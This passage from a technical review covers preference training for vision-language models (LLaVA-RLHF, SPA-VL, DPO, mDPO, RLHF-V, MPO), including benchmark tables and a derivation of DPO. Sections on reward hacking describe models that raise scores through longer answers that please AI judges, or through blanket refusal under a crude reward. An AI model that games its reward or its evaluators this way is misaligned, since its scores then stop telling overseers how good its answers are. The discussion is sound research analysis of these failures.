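LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination rate may hide an improvement in accuracy per claim. The metric counts an answer as bad if it has even one false claim, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Suppose that the 7B model's answers grew from three claims to six, and that errors are independent. A rate of 67% with three claims would mean that about 31% of claims are false, while 68% with six would mean only about 17%. But Sun and colleagues do not report the number of claims, and a user would still find a false statement in about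 two answers out of three.

The LLaVA-RLHF paper's abstract claims a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other baselines. The comparison in its results that comes closest to that figure is between the 13B LLaVA-RLHF, which scored 2.53, and the original 7B LLaVA, which scored 1.55. These models differ in size and SFT data as well as in RLHF. LLaVA-RLHF scored 16% higher than its own SFT model at 7B and 4% higher at 13B. Its hallucination rate was considerably lower than the original LLaVA's, but the better SFT data accounted for the entire reduction.

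A model can also score well on this scale without answering the questions. An answer such as "I can't tell from this image" should get a 3, because it is uninformative but contains no hallucination. A model that gave this answer to all 96 questions would score higher than every model Sun and colleagues tested. They recommend using MMHal-Bench together with LLaVA-Bench for this reason.

It is best to report the score and the hallucination rate together. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report both in *Beyond Saying Less* for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 3.26 with a hallucination rate of 39.6% before they trained it.

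### Longer answers and reward hacking

Researchers use the term over-optimisation for training that continues to raise the reward after the answers have stopped improving. In his RLHF textbook, Lambert describes a typical run in which the reward keeps climbing while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between reward and quality grows as the optimisation gets stronger.

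In Sun and colleagues' ablation, plain RLHF with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score but not the MMHal-Bench score. They blame longer answers for the lack of improvement on MMHal-Bench. This is plausible, but they don't report answer lengths or the reward during training.

Whether this run counts as reward hacking depends on whether GPT-4, the judge on LLaVA-Bench, also gives long answers higher scores. If it does, the policy could have exploited both the reward model and the benchmark by writing longer answers.

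Sun and colleagues conclude that the fact-augmented version effectively minimises hallucination, but its hallucination rate of 68% is no better than the SFT model's. They do not report the rate for plain RLHF. It may have been higher, in which case the added facts and penalties brought it back down.

A reward model can also be useful without PPO, for instance to remove bad examples from the SFT data. Filtering LLaVA's SFT data this way raised its LLaVA-Bench score by less than a point, while plain RLHF after SFT on the unfiltered data raised it by 4.4 points. Zang and colleagues propose using their reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, to clean data. They show low-scoring examples with hallucinations or mismatched images, but do not train a model on the cleaned data.

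### How much of IXC-2.5-Chat's gain comes from length

PPO improved IXC-2.5-Chat far more than it improved LLaVA-RLHF on open-ended questions. IXC-2.5-Chat's score almost doubled on WildVision, which uses prompts from real users. Zang and colleagues also trained a version without their length filter, which removes preference pairs in which the preferred answer is much longer. In a separate test, they generated four answers to each question with IXC-2.5-Chat and used the reward model to pick the best.

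| Benchmark | SFT model | PPO with length filter | PPO without length filter | With filter, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision (user prompts) | 37.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| MIA (following instructions) | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 87.3 |
| MM-MT (conversation) | 3.85 | 5.70 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| MM-Vet v2 (mixed skills) | 45.8 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| Average tokens per answer | not reported | 274 | 361 | 283 |

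Without the filter, answers were 32% longer and all four scores went up. Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to judges that favour long answers even when the extra detail is unnecessary. They kept the filter anyway because they wanted to improve users' experience rather than benchmark scores.

The ablation suggests that length explains only a small part of the WildVision gain. The 87 extra tokens added 1.6 points. At that rate, all 274 tokens in an average answer would account for about 5 points of the 37-point gain. But the first few sentences probably matter more than the last few, so this estimate could be too low if the SFT model's answers were very short. On MIA, removing the filter added 3.0 points, nearly as much as the 3.6 points PPO had added with the filter in place, so a gain of that size on MIA could be mostly due to length.

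Choosing the best of four answers by reward raised the WildVision score by 3.1 points with only nine more tokens per answer, so the reward model's scores must reflect something judges like besides length.

The gain from PPO may be in style. In one example, a user asks how to make a room look more professional. Both the SFT model and IXC-2.5-Chat give a long numbered list, but IXC-2.5-Chat's has more sections, with bullet points under each. GPT-4o labelled part of the preference data, and the benchmarks use judges such as GPT-4o. PPO could therefore have trained the policy to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly, which only partly overlap with the answers people prefer. Having human raters compare answers of similar length would help to separate GPT-4o's preferences from people's.

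Zang and colleagues also report no hallucination benchmark for IXC-2.5-Chat. AI judges rate its answers clearly higher, but there is no evidence on whether those answers are more faithful to the image.

### Safety training with PPO and DPO

PPO can also be used to train a VLM to refuse harmful requests. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of about 93,000 training pairs for this. They searched for web images in 53 categories of harm, had Gemini write questions about them, and collected answers from 12 models. GPT-4V chose the better answer in each pair based on both harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair in both orders, and the team kept only consistent verdicts.

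They then trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on this data with either PPO or DPO. The PPO run used the same KL coefficient and advantage settings as LLaVA-RLHF. HarmEval measures how often the model gives unsafe answers to a set of 265 questions. MM-SafetyBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, including requests that put the harmful words in a picture. HelpEval measures how often GPT-4V prefers the model's answer to its own, counting only questions where both answers are safe. All figures are percentages.

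| Training pairs | MM-SafetyBench, PPO | MM-SafetyBench, DPO | HarmEval, PPO | HarmEval, DPO | HelpEval, PPO | HelpEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 41.89 | 26.04 | 28.61 | 35.65 |
| About 5,000 | 10.27 | 4.46 | 10.19 | 1.89 | 48.54 | 42.86 |
| About 10,000 | 4.32 | 2.53 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 67.60 | 40.85 |
| About 30,000 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 52.09 | 45.72 |
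| About 90,000 | 0.45 | 1.49 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 71.04 | 50.63 |

Before this training, LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 44% of the HarmEval questions, and 21% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded. PPO and DPO both nearly eliminated these failures, but DPO needed less data. With 90,000 training pairs, the two methods differed by only two unsafe answers on HarmEval.

PPO's advantage was in helpfulness. It scored higher than DPO on HelpEval at every dataset size from 5,000 pairs upwards, and by 20 points at the largest. However, PPO's score fell by 15 points between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs and then rose by 19, so single runs are not very reliable. On 100 text-only prompts that test helpfulness, both methods scored 70.0 with the full dataset.

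Length could again be part of the explanation. The preferred answers in SPA-VL are 21% longer on average than the rejected ones, so a reward model could learn to favour longer answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not report how long the trained models' answers are. A score of 71% would also imply that a 7B LLaVA was a better assistant than GPT-4V, which seems unlikely. The team built HelpEval in much the same way as HarmEval, and GPT-4V may have been too cautious on many of its questions.

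They also compared training the connector with leaving it frozen, using 30,000 pairs. They conclude that training it makes the model safer on tests with images and suggest that it helps the model detect harmful content. With DPO, successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench fell from 1.64% to 0.60%. With PPO, they fell from 0.89% to 0.74%, which works out to one attack out of 672. PPO's answers did improve on another measure, in which GPT-4V judged how harmless they were compared with the original model's.

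### What happened to general ability

Researchers often call a loss of ability after RLHF an alignment tax. On MMBench, LLaVA-RLHF shows a slight loss of 0.7 points at 7B and a larger gain at 13B. The 7B model lost 4.1 points on logical reasoning but gained the same amount on fine-grained comparisons between objects. Sun and colleagues expect that RLHF will not damage larger models, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

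IXC-2.5-Chat's scores changed little on nine benchmarks with short, checkable answers. The changes ranged from −1.7 points on ChartQA to +3.1 on TextVQA and averaged +0.7. Its PPO data included some maths and document prompts specifically to protect these abilities, and this seems to have worked. The small changes also suggest that the large gains in open-ended chat did not come from a much better understanding of images, because at least some of that improvement would probably have appeared on these benchmarks too.

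The SPA-VL models, whose training was all about safety, lost more:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 7B | After PPO, 90,000 pairs | After DPO, 90,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (objects in the image) | 85.85 | 82.14 | 80.28 |
| GQA (visual reasoning) | 61.99 | 60.65 | 58.64 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 46.07 | 44.64 | 43.64 |
| ScienceQA | 70.43 | 68.47 | 68.99 |
| MMBench | 64.78 | 63.92 | 64.52 |
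| VizWiz (questions from blind users) | 53.97 | 57.31 | 57.69 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that general ability does not significantly decline. That is fair for most of the benchmarks, but POPE scores fell by 3.7 points with PPO and 5.6 with DPO, which is not trivial for a model that should describe images accurately.

One possible cause, suggested by LLaVA-RLHF's POPE results, is that the model became less likely to say that an object was present. Its F1 score fell at both sizes, but its accuracy hardly changed. At 7B, average accuracy over POPE's three sets of questions went from 83.1% to 82.9%, while the share of "yes" answers fell from 47% to 42%, so the model invented fewer objects but missed more real ones. Safety training could have a similar effect, since it rewards refusal and caution. Many VizWiz questions have no answer in the photograph, so more caution would also explain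 the gain there.

### Over-optimisation in newer VLMs

Recent experiments measure over-optimisation more directly, although they use automated rewards and methods related to GRPO instead of PPO with human preferences. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models on questions that the model should either answer or refuse. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A second also checked for keywords from the correct answer, and a third added a keyword check for objects in the image. A much larger VLM then judged whether each response showed reward hacking.

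| Model size | Form only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The 2B model's form-only reward rose throughout training, while the judge rated its answers lower and lower. Larger models hacked the reward less, but the judge still rated 55% of the 32B model's responses worse than the SFT model's. A reward this crude is easy to hack, so these results don't show how much hacking to expect with a good reward model.

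The results for the better reward, which used answer keywords, are more worrying. The 32B model improved by an average of 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, but 26% of its responses were worse than before. LLaVA-RLHF and IXC-2.5-Chat could have similar losses that their average scores don't show.

Checking for image keywords made things worse at every size, because a model can name objects without looking at them properly. Yao and colleagues report that a VLM judge works better. Adding one to the reward on chart questions lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The task changed along with the verifier, although they present this as a comparison of verifiers alone. The same VLM provided the reward and measured the result, so the trained model may have just learned what that judge accepts.

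Over-optimisation can make answers shorter as well as longer. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a learned reward model and raised its average on three maths benchmarks from 39.3 to 42.3. The average reached 44.4 when rules checked the questions with known answers and the reward model scored only the open-ended ones. They attribute the gap to the reward model's tendency to score wordy explanations above correct ones. Without a length term in the reward, however, their models drifted towards answers that were too short and often incomplete.

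To fix this, they penalised a wrong answer if it was shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. Unlike LLaVA-RLHF's length penalty, this one never applies to correct answers. It raised the MathVerse score from 41.9 to 44.5 but lowered the MATH-Vision score from 25.9 to 24.1.

Long and colleagues found the same drift when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to avoid naming objects that are not in the image. After GRPO, its detailed descriptions were more faithful, but the average number of facts in each fell from 41.6 to 31.7. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell to 24.3. The reward applied to the whole description, so one invented object could count against every true statement around it, and the model could avoid that most easily by mentioning fewer things.

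## Direct preference optimisation: training without a reward model or PPO

In PPO-based RLHF, a reward model learns from human preference pairs, and the policy then learns from the reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train the policy directly on the pairs. DPO keeps the same objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty, but turns it into a loss that can be minimised much like the SFT loss.

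### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

For one image $I$ and question $x$, the objective can be rewritten by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\,e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

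The denominator on the right becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by $Z(I,x)$, its sum over all possible answers:

$$\pi^*(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\,e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(I,x)$. $Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

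In the invented motorcycle example, the reference model gave "a man", "a woman" and "nobody" probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and their scores were −1, −1 and +2. With $\beta = 2$, the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. With $\beta = 0.1$, it answers "nobody" practically every time.

With only three possible answers, $Z$ is easy to compute. A real model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can add them up. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

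$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question about the same image. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z$, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

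This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, known as the implicit reward. The equivalence with RLHF is exact only under ideal conditions, including preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and enough pairs to determine the rewards. With a limited dataset, the loss does not directly constrain answers that appear in no pair.

### One pair, worked through

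Suppose that an annotator preferred "nobody is riding it" to "the rider is a woman". After some training, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and about a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$,

$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$$

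At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. The gradient for one pair with margin $m$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)\big]$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, so a pair contributes less to the update as the policy learns it. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model's output could degenerate.

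Only the gap between the log-ratios affects the loss. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, but the preferred answer is then only 37% as likely as under the reference model. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared, which may be worse than either answer in the pair. Several DPO variants for VLMs add a term to prevent this.

### What leaves the pipeline and what stays

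| Part of the pipeline | With PPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Starting model for the policy | The same |
| Reference model | Frozen, usually a copy of the SFT model | The same |
| Preference pairs | Train the reward model | Train the policy |
| Reward model | Scores each new answer | Not needed |
| Critic | Predicts the remaining reward | Not needed |
| Answers written during training | New ones at every step | None |

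PPO for the 7B LLaVA-RLHF used four models with a total of 40 billion parameters. DPO on the same policy would need two models with a total of 14 billion. Because the preference pairs do not change during training, a team can compute the reference model's probabilities once and remove that model from memory. Yu and colleagues trained the 13B RLHF-V model with their variant of DPO in less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

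In the original experiments, which used text models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. The evidence for VLMs is more mixed. In the SPA-VL safety experiments, for instance, DPO needed less data than PPO but produced less helpful answers.

### How the loss can fall without the picture

The DPO loss includes the image, but the policy can lower the loss without using the image. In the motorcycle pair, the policy can learn to make "nobody is riding it" more likely and "the rider is a woman" less likely for every photograph of a motorcycle. The log-ratios would still be +2 and −3, and the loss would still fall to 0.47. The policy would then give the wrong answer more often when there is a rider.

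Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, an early version of VLFeedback, then repeated the training without the images. The model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench. They call the problem unconditional preference, because the model learns which text to prefer regardless of the image.

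Researchers found a similar result with reward models, which ranked familiar pairs almost as well without the images. This is unsurprising, since DPO trains an implicit reward with the same kind of loss and data. DPO has no separate reward model, so the policy learns the same shortcuts directly.

### mDPO: pairs that differ only in the image

In mDPO, the remedy is an extra pair in which the question and answer stay the same but the image changes. Let $I_w$ be the original image and $I_l$ a version with less of the relevant information. The extra loss is

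$$L_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I_w,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I_l,x)}\right)$$

If the policy raises the probability of "nobody is riding it" equally for both images, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss stays at 0.69, so favouring certain wording regardless of the image doesn't reduce the loss. If the log-ratio is +2 for the original image and −1 for the damaged one, the margin is 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.55.

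Wang, Zhou and colleagues also added an anchor, which discourages the policy from making the preferred answer less likely:

$$L_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I_w,x)} - \delta\right)$$

mDPO sets $\delta$ to 0. The anchor loss is then 0.60 for the log-ratios +2 and −3, and 0.74 for −1 and −6, which have the same DPO loss. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO, image and anchor losses.

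The table shows results for two VLMs. Object HalBench measures the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the image, and AMBER's coverage is the share of objects in the image that the model mentions.

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| With DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
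| With mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| With DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| With mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Ordinary DPO raised LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, while mDPO lowered it slightly. Bunny improved more with mDPO, but its coverage fell by eight points, so some of its improvement probably came from mentioning fewer objects. Wang, Zhou and colleagues consider this drop minor. LLaVA's coverage did not fall, so mentioning fewer objects cannot explain its improvement.

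When Bunny is tested on MMHal-Bench, about half of mDPO's advantage over DPO comes from the 12 questions with a false premise, such as the one about the motorcycle rider. On these, Bunny's average rating was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Using the picture should help most on questions like these, although 12 is a small sample.

The ablations on Bunny show how much each part contributed:

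| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image pairs | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| Full mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| Full mDPO, with a random image as $I_l$ | 2.81 | 46% | 40.7% |
| Full mDPO, with a larger crop as $I_l$ | 2.92 | 42% | 33.7% |

The image pairs helped more than the anchor. On MMHal-Bench, the image pairs alone raised the score by 0.22 and the anchor alone by 0.08, while the two together raised it by 0.68. Wang, Zhou and colleagues fairly call the image pairs crucial, but most of the gain appeared only when both were used.

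The choice of the worse image also matters. A random image is too easy to tell apart from the original, and on Object HalBench it was no better than using the anchor without any image pairs. The default is a random crop of 0–20% of the original. It is unclear from the paper whether the crop keeps or removes that share, but the explanation that the result "contains insufficient visual information" suggests that it keeps it.

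### RLHF-V: more weight on the corrected words

mDPO changes the image, whereas RLHF-V changes how much each word counts. Its pairs consist of a model's answer and a human correction, so the annotators have already marked where the answer went wrong. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens with equal weight. Yu and colleagues use a weighted average instead:

$$\log \pi(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log p(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log p(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t})\right]$$

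Here $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. They set $\gamma$ to 5. In a 60-token answer with 10 corrected tokens, $N$ is 100, and the corrected tokens have 50% of the weight instead of 17%.

Dividing by $N$ also changes the effect of $\beta$. If each of the 10 corrected tokens has a log-ratio of 0.2 and the rest have zero, ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the answer an implicit reward of 0.2. RLHF-V gives it only 0.05, despite using a larger $\beta$ of 0.5. Copying a value of $\beta$ from one variant to the other would therefore change the training considerably.

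The extra weight only slightly changed how often the model hallucinated. Image handling mattered at least as much. Many training programs randomly crop images to add variety, but a crop can remove an object that the answer mentions. When Yu and colleagues restored cropping, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, and accuracy on VQA-v2 fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. Cropping can help in mDPO because the loss treats the cropped image as the worse match for the answer, whereas ordinary training teaches the model to give the same answer even when the crop has removed the evidence for it.

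Yu and colleagues also measured how often models invent objects that usually belong to a scene, such as a person in a street. They compared the hallucination rate for common objects across all images with the rate in scenes where those objects are typical. The rate in typical scenes was higher by an average of 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.2 for LLaVA-RLHF and 1.7 for RLHF-V. This suggests that RLHF-V relies less on guessing from context, but the comparison leaves out its starting model, Muffin, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the corrections.

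### MM-DPO: more weight on clear preferences

MM-DPO, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues used with the MM-RLHF dataset, gives more weight to pairs of answers in which one is clearly better. Their annotators ranked several answers to each question, and the team trained on every pair with different ranks. Answers ranked 1 and 4 usually differ more in quality than answers ranked 3 and 4, but ordinary DPO treats both pairs alike.

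They measured the gap with their critique-writing reward model. If $\delta$ is its score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, then $\beta$ for that pair is

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\,\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

The default $\beta_0$ is 0.1. The parameter $w$ sets the largest increase, and $k$ controls how quickly $\beta$ rises. With $w = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$, for example, $\beta$ is about 0.105 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.143 for a gap of 4. When the reward model scores the annotators' preferred response below the rejected one, $\delta$ is negative and the formula alone would push $\beta$ below 0.1. The team therefore restricts $\beta$ to the range from $\beta_0$ to $(1 + w)\beta_0$, so these pairs keep the default value.

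At the start of training, the pair with $\beta = 0.143$ gets about 1.4 times the gradient of the pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the same effect as giving it 1.4 times the weight. But it also reaches a margin of 0.5 sooner, when its log-ratios are 3.5 apart rather than 5. The policy therefore learns clear pairs faster, but their gradient fades sooner than it would with a larger weight alone.

MM-DPO doesn't need a critic, PPO or new answers during training, but it still needs a good reward model, and having to train one reduces the work that DPO saves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues first tried to set $\beta$ from DPO's implicit reward, which would have avoided the extra model, but this did not work. They suggest that the implicit reward was too unreliable on multimodal data, or that human-ranked pairs contain too little noise for the method to help.

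The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision win rate | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Average unsafe behaviour | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Harmful text requests not refused | 60.4% | 10.6% |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 38.54% | 38.54% |
| Descriptions with an invented object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| High-resolution questions (MME-RealWorld, English) | 48.4% | 47.0% |
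| Identifying dangerous items and risks | 82.0% | 76.0% |

The largest gains were in conversation and safety, as with PPO. Hallucination changed little. The model refused harmful requests much more often but became worse at identifying dangerous items in pictures, so these are evidently separate skills.

The baseline model had no preference training, so the figures combine the effects of the data and the weighting. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran an ablation on a fifth of the data. They report that training on the dataset with ordinary DPO brought a general improvement, and that the weighting added to it.

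### MPO: adding quality and imitation

Long reasoning exposes another weakness of DPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that InternVL2-8B did worse on the maths benchmark MathVista when it reasoned step by step (56.8%) than when it answered directly (58.3%). They blame SFT, which trains the model only on continuing correct reference text. In use, the model continues from its own text, mistakes included, and a long chain of reasoning gives it more chances to go wrong.

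For mixed preference optimisation (MPO), Wang et al. (2024) built a dataset of about three million preference pairs, mostly from the InternVL2 models' own answers. For questions with a known answer, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For the rest, they cut one of the model's answers in half and had the model finish it without seeing the image. They labelled the original answer as preferred and the new version as rejected. Like mDPO, this targets the problem of models learning preferences while ignoring the image. But the model could still learn a shortcut from the text. For questions without a known answer, the preferred answers average 211 tokens and the rejected ones 171, so a preference for longer answers could also lower the loss.

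When they trained on large preference datasets with DPO alone, the models sometimes repeated themselves or failed to give sensible reasoning. Mixed preference optimisation (MPO) therefore combines three losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MPO}} = w_p L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + w_q L_{\mathrm{quality}} + w_g L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

The weights $w_p$, $w_q$ and $w_g$ balance the three losses. The quality loss applies to each answer separately, pushing the implicit reward of the preferred answer above a threshold and that of the rejected answer below it. The threshold is a moving average of earlier rewards. The loss term for the preferred answer has the same form as mDPO's anchor. The SFT loss trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer and is averaged over that answer's tokens.

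Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained InternVL2-8B by SFT on the preferred answers alone, to test what the rejected answers contributed. All the scores below are for step-by-step reasoning.

| Training of InternVL2-8B | M3CoT (reasoning) | MathVista | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.0 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 82.9 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 67.8 | 64.2 | 53.8 | 84.0 |
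| MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 88.1 |

MPO gave the best result on every benchmark, but SFT accounted for 7.4 of the 10.2 points gained on MathVista. The 22-point gain on M3CoT probably overstates the general improvement, because the preference data included questions from the same source. MPO also raised the 76B model's score from 67.5 to 70.9 on MathVista and from 23.7 to 30.6 on the harder MathVision benchmark.

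In a comparison of algorithms, DPO and its close variants did little to make step-by-step answers better than direct ones. Adding the SFT loss fixed this in every variant. Versions that updated the reference model during training, or had none, also did worse, so the researchers recommend keeping it frozen. However, InternVL-1B did better without the SFT loss in the MM-DPO experiments. The loss may matter most for long reasoning, where the model has to stay coherent over hundreds of tokens.

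### Pairs from other models and pairs from the policy itself

Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, while on-policy training uses answers that the current policy has just written. Many projects fall in between. For MPO, Wang, Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the InternVL2 models before training and did not replace them as the policy changed.

Offline pairs are easy to reuse, and they can contain good answers that the policy would never find by itself. This may partly explain why stronger models' answers worked better than LLaVA-OneVision 7B's own in the MM-RLHF experiments, although the labels also differed.

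The main argument for on-policy pairs is that they contain the policy's current mistakes. Making a bad answer less likely has no visible effect if the policy would never have written it. Good answers from other models can also be hard to learn. Suppose the policy gives the tokens of its own answers an average probability of 0.5, but only 0.3 for those of a 100-token answer from a stronger model. The stronger model's answer would need its log-ratio to rise by $100 \times \ln(0.5/0.3) \approx 51$ for its tokens to reach the same average probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 20 between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers already gives a margin of 2, which reduces the pair's gradient weight to less than a quarter of its initial value. DPO can therefore train the policy to tell the two answers apart long before the policy is likely to write the better one.

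Experiments on text models fit this explanation. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that offline data made models better at identifying which answer people prefer, while on-policy data made them better at writing answers.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) addresses the problem by adding a step before DPO. GPT-4V corrects the policy's own answers, and SFT on the corrections makes them more likely under the policy. DPO then starts from the fine-tuned model. With only 4,800 examples, this method, OPA-DPO, did better on hallucination benchmarks than earlier methods with more data. The original DPO paper similarly recommends fine-tuning on the preferred answers first when the model that wrote the pairs is not available.

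The RLHF-V data gives some indirect evidence that corrections help more when they are made to the model's own answers. Annotators had corrected Muffin's answers, and adding the corrections after fine-tuning on VQA-v2 lowered Muffin's hallucination rate by a further 15% or so in relative terms. The same approach lowered LLaVA's rate by only about 6%. The two models differ in other ways, so the source of the answers may not be the only reason for the gap.

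RLAIF-V repeats the process, which researchers call iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates new answers, an open model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. This keeps the pairs close to what the policy generates, but it brings back two steps that DPO was supposed to remove, generating answers and scoring them. The resulting data is also useful offline, for training models that did not generate it. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on RLAIF-V's pairs, the share of its descriptions with an invented object fell from 18.4% to 7.3%.

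A team can combine offline and online DPO. Apple's *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compares the two and reports that combining them can improve a VLM in some scenarios. Later results also give reason to doubt that on-policy data is always better.

In 2026, Long and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the DPO variants, they sampled answers from the starting model and had Qwen3.6-27B label them. The on-policy methods, GRPO and SCAPO, learned from the policy's latest answers, using detailed labels of which objects were in each image. The caption scores below combine accuracy and coverage, so a model cannot get a high score by mentioning very little.

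| Training | AMBER captions | COCO captions | AMBER yes/no accuracy | PhD (hallucination questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 61.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4 | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8 | 66.6 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

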